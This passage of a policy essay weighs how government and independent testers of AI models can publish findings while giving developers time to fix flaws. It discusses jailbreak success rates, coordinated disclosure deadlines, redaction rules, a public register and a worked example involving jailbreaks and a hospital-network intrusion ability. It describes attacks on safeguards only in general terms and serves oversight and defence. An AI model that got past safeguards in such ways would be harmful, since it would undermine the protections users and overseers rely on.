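For now, readers often have to rely on tests by an interested party. In an analysis of GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The result is plausible and fits CAISI's earlier findings about Chinese models, but Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's. CAISI has the staff and access to run the same attacks on both models, and readers would have more reason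 to trust its result if they knew it would publish Claude's score even if Claude did badly.

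## How could testers both secure repairs and publish?

If CAISI wanted readers to believe that it would publish a bad score for Claude, it could commit before the test to what it would publish and when. The commitment would also have to give Anthropic time to repair any flaw that attackers could use. To allow for both repair and disclosure, testers could delay publication until the flaw is repaired, publish only part of a report, include the developer's reply, keep a public register of tests, or show the full findings only to legislators, though each option involves a tradeoff.

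### Waiting for the repair

Testers could set a deadline for disclosure, as software researchers do. They would report a jailbreak privately and publish once the developer had blocked it or, say, 30 days had passed, whichever came first. The developer would get a fair chance to fix the flaw, and everyone else would learn about it up to a month late.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has worked with AISI on how developers should handle such reports. Their guidance covers programmes through which outsiders report ways around a model's safeguards, sometimes for a reward. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that it draws on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The two agencies want developers to have mature security practices before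 inviting reports, which they may otherwise mishandle.

The agencies also advised developers to set a clear scope, deal first with the weaknesses their own staff can find, and make every report easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique ID. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists these principles and the agencies' warning that sorting the reports can take a lot of work. Project Glasswing's backlog suggests the warning was justified.

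Despite the magazine's headline, the guidance is mainly about how developers receive reports from the public. The agencies left open how public the programmes should be. They also asked how companies should cooperate when the same attack works on several models, which matters for setting a publication deadline. A jailbreak that Anthropic blocks in a week may still work on a Google model, and publishing it then would expose Google's customers. It would be safer for testers to tell every affected developer at once, then publish when all of them have fixed the problem or the deadline has passed.

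### Publishing a summary and restricting the rest

Testers can publish sooner if they split the report in two. The public part names the model and gives the result. A restricted annex with the prompts, methods and logs goes only to the developer and to officials who need it. The public then has to take the result largely on trust.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a very short summary of this kind in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. They announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

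The developers made these findings themselves, and the weaknesses are in mathematics that many organisations use, so no single company can patch them. But the statement shows that a warning can be useful without the details. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A bank can start doing the same without knowing which algorithm is weak. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look before most organisations had moved.

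The secrecy still caused problems. A bank with hundreds of systems can't tell which to move first. Readers also had trouble judging the danger, because the government described it in two ways on 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A threat can be significant without being immediate, but outsiders can't tell without details whether the officials meant that.

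The companies gave no date for releasing more of their findings. They could at least have published a hash of the full findings, as Anthropic does in its Glasswing ledger, so that readers could check any later release against it.

### What may a developer remove?

Once testers split a report into public and restricted parts, somebody has to decide what to restrict. Developers have real secrets to protect, but they may also be tempted to hide embarrassing results.

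Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed one rule for separating the two. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other leading developers. As Charnock and colleagues describe his terms, the developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

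Charnock and colleagues apply this rule to the two fuller options on their scale of public disclosure, which runs from nothing to a detailed report:

- **No information.** This carries the least risk for the developer, but outsiders can't hold anyone to account for a review they have never heard of.
- **A statement that the review took place.** The public learns the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. Some readers may wrongly assume that a company that took part must be safe.
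- **A summary report.** It gives the main findings and recommendations, what access the evaluators had and how uncertain they are. Readers can't check the evidence, and the parties may argue over what to include. A developer might want to leave out a near-miss because nobody was hurt.
- **A detailed report.** It adds the methods, evidence and reasoning. It takes longer to prepare and is more likely to reveal something sensitive.

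For both kinds of report, the evaluator would have the final say over the text and could tell readers whether the removed material affected the conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for an earlier report and let METR publish it without their approval, but the report doesn't mark every place where supporting context is missing.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

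The first results, in November, were mixed. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which is broader than Amodei's rule, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

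One of those conclusions was unfavourable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed this finding to be published, but without much of the evidence readers would need to judge it.

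A summary can also mislead by being vague about a number. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who read only the public version might have guessed 1.3. A public summary should therefore give the estimate and its range, as well as whether the estimate is above or below a threshold.

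In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra makes a broader objection to publishing conclusions without evidence. Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see how an evaluator reached a conclusion to decide whether to believe it.

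This is a bigger problem for METR's subject than for most of what AISI and CAISI test, because METR depended on Anthropic's internal records. A government team that breaks a safeguard produces its own evidence, such as the hours it needed and the share of harmful requests that got through. It can publish those figures without revealing how the developer trains its models.

### Adding a reply and keeping a register

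Testers could also publish the developer's response beside their findings. Charnock and colleagues want developers to say which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and who will be responsible, and to explain why they reject any others. Publishing the response would have been useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, because a reader who saw only the known jailbreaks would have missed OpenAI's argument that its other protections would catch attackers.

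Waiting for a company's response delays publication, and the company may use the time for public relations. Testers could limit both problems by giving the company ten days to respond and publishing on the eleventh, with or without a reply.

A public register would reveal much less about each model but would cover every test. It would list the model, the dates of testing, and how many flaws the developer had fixed and how many remained open. Simple counts can mislead, since a developer with ten trivial open flaws would look worse than one with a single grave flaw. Testers would need to grade the flaws by severity, and the NCSC and AISI have acknowledged that it is unclear how to do that without knowing where people will use the model.

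British ministers have already published part of what a register would contain. In July 2026, six months after declining to say which models AISI had received, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, eWeek reported. A register would add the model names and dates. In September, it would have shown that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

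### Telling only a committee

A legislative committee with security clearances could read the full reports, including the classified parts, and check whether the government had acted on a serious finding. But buyers and researchers would learn nothing, and committee members couldn't cite the reports in debate.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, publishes its own reports. The prime minister can require it to leave out sensitive material, but the committee must then tell Parliament that something is missing. A committee that read AI test reports could work the same way. It would provide a good check on what testers leave out, though it wouldn't adequately replace publication.

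### One procedure for three findings

These arrangements can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. A workable procedure might have four rules:

1. Before a test starts, the testers enter the model in the register and list the measurements they will publish. The entry becomes public when the model launches, or after 90 days if it hasn't launched.
2. The testers report each flaw to the developer at once, under a unique ID. The developer has 30 days to repair it.
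3. A disclosure officer, who has no part in negotiating access, decides what to publish. The developer can correct errors and ask for removals on Amodei's four grounds. Security agencies can ask for the removal of classified passages. The officer publishes the number of removals and says whether they affect the conclusions.
4. A cleared legislative committee receives everything, including the removed passages.

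Suppose a developer gives the testers a new model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 2 April. The testers find two jailbreaks and one dangerous ability.

The testers find the first jailbreak on 8 March, after nine hours of work, and report it the same day. The developer blocks it by 18 March. The testers then try the original attack and 20 variations, and three of the variations still work. The developer broadens the repair, and by 27 March all 21 attacks fail. On launch day, the officer publishes how long the first jailbreak took to find, a general description of the weakness, and the results of both rounds of retesting. The prompts stay in the restricted annex because they might help someone find another variation that works.

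The second jailbreak, which the testers report on 10 March, is harder to block. The developer decides to launch anyway, arguing that it can detect and ban anyone who uses the attack. On 2 April the register shows one serious flaw still open. Criminals can learn from this that there is a flaw to find, but OpenAI disclosed the same about GPT-5.3-Codex, and customers can use the information to limit what they let the model do.

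The 30 days run out on 9 April. The officer can allow one 14-day extension if the developer has a repair plan with dates and nobody has seen the attack in use. The officer must record any extension in the register. Without an extension, the officer publishes a warning that day. The warning names the model and the kind of harm, suggests precautions and includes the developer's reply, but does not describe the attack. A fuller report follows when the developer has repaired the flaw and the testers have checked the repair.

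On 12 March the testers discover that the model can break into a simulated hospital network without help. Nobody is going to patch this ability, so the testers don't wait for a repair and immediately tell the developer and the agency that helps hospitals defend their networks. The officer asks the agency whether publishing the result would expose any intelligence, then publishes it on 2 April with the success rate, the limits of the simulation and advice for hospitals. AISI's report on Mythos Preview is a good example to follow.

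If the launch slips, the officer publishes the hospital result by 11 April without the model's name, which can wait until the model is on sale. Hospitals need to know that AI can now do this, because other developers may soon release models with the same ability.

Testing a model's abilities sometimes uncovers a flaw in someone else's product, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests did in cryptography. The testers should report the flaw to whoever maintains the product and start the 30 days. If no single party maintains it and the fix will take years, a bare warning like the one of 5 December is reasonable, but the officer should also set a date to reconsider what to withhold.

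### If the developer refuses

The procedure doesn't force developers to hand over a model. If a developer refuses, the register records the request and the refusal, and the testers examine the public version after launch as ordinary customers. They can still find jailbreaks and report them under the same 30-day rule. But the developer will have released the model with those flaws, and the testers may underestimate its abilities because they can't switch off its safeguards.

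A reluctant developer might agree to a test if it could block publication of the findings afterwards. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause of this kind, under which the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. This is better than a refusal, because the developer at least learns about its model's flaws. However, developers would use the clause mostly when the results were bad. In the laboratory game about secret numbers, players thought too well of those who stayed silent, so a blank entry in the register would probably mislead people. The entry should state that the developer blocked publication.

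Sometimes a government causes the refusal. If the White House asks an American company to keep a model from AISI, no British procedure will get AISI access to it, but the register could record the reason so that readers don't blame the company.

Legislation could stop developers from refusing their own governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law in November that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic would face those requirements too, though it would benefit if the law made its competitors bear costs that it already bears voluntarily.

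### If an agency classifies too much

A security agency that can ask for passages to be removed might ask for the whole report to be removed. The procedure makes this harder by requiring the agency to give a reason for each passage, and the register would show how many findings it had classified. But the disclosure officer can't overrule a lawful classification. In the worst case, the public learns only that a test took place, and the committee has to press the agency to release more.

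Part of the problem is that one agency has too many jobs. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake.

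The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models against the standard. These centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which could be a problem when the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

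NIST would also publish the criteria for choosing those trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order gives no public criteria, so a power company can't tell whether it qualifies for early access to a model it could use to find weaknesses in its own systems. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about any model's flaws, so the government could publish them whether or not it released test results.

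The research centres could catch technical errors in a secret test, but they would be less useful against excessive secrecy. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre may readily tell its sponsor that a benchmark is faulty but be much less willing to argue for publishing the results.

### If the testers want to please their government

This is the hardest case, because the testers run the procedure themselves. A tester that wants to make its country's companies look good can publish bad news about foreign models promptly and keep finding reasons to delay bad news about domestic ones. The register would at least expose this, for example by listing 40 tests of American models with no reports and five tests of Chinese models with five reports.

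The testers could also favour their own country's companies during testing, before there are any findings to delay. They might spend three days attacking an American model and three weeks attacking a Chinese one, then truthfully report that they had found fewer flaws in the American model. The register should therefore include the hours spent on each test, and the testers should use the same core set of tests for every model. Outside researchers can repeat some of these tests on the public versions. AISI and CAISI could test the same models separately and compare results, since a British team has less reason to protect American companies.

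Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators declare and manage conflicts of interest and have no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. They also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a developer they have assessed, though the shortage of qualified people would make both harder. These measures would help keep testers from becoming too friendly with a company, but they wouldn't protect the head of a government institute from a minister who disliked a report.

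Testers can announce a publication policy, but they can also break it, as Anthropic did when it left serious flaws in other people's software unpublished past its own deadline. A clause requiring publication in each access agreement would be firmer. If OpenAI had agreed in writing to publication after 30 days, officials couldn't claim they were staying silent to respect OpenAI's confidentiality. A legal duty to publish would be firmer still, because a minister couldn't quietly drop it. The same law could give the disclosure officer a fixed term, so the government couldn't dismiss them for publishing an awkward result.
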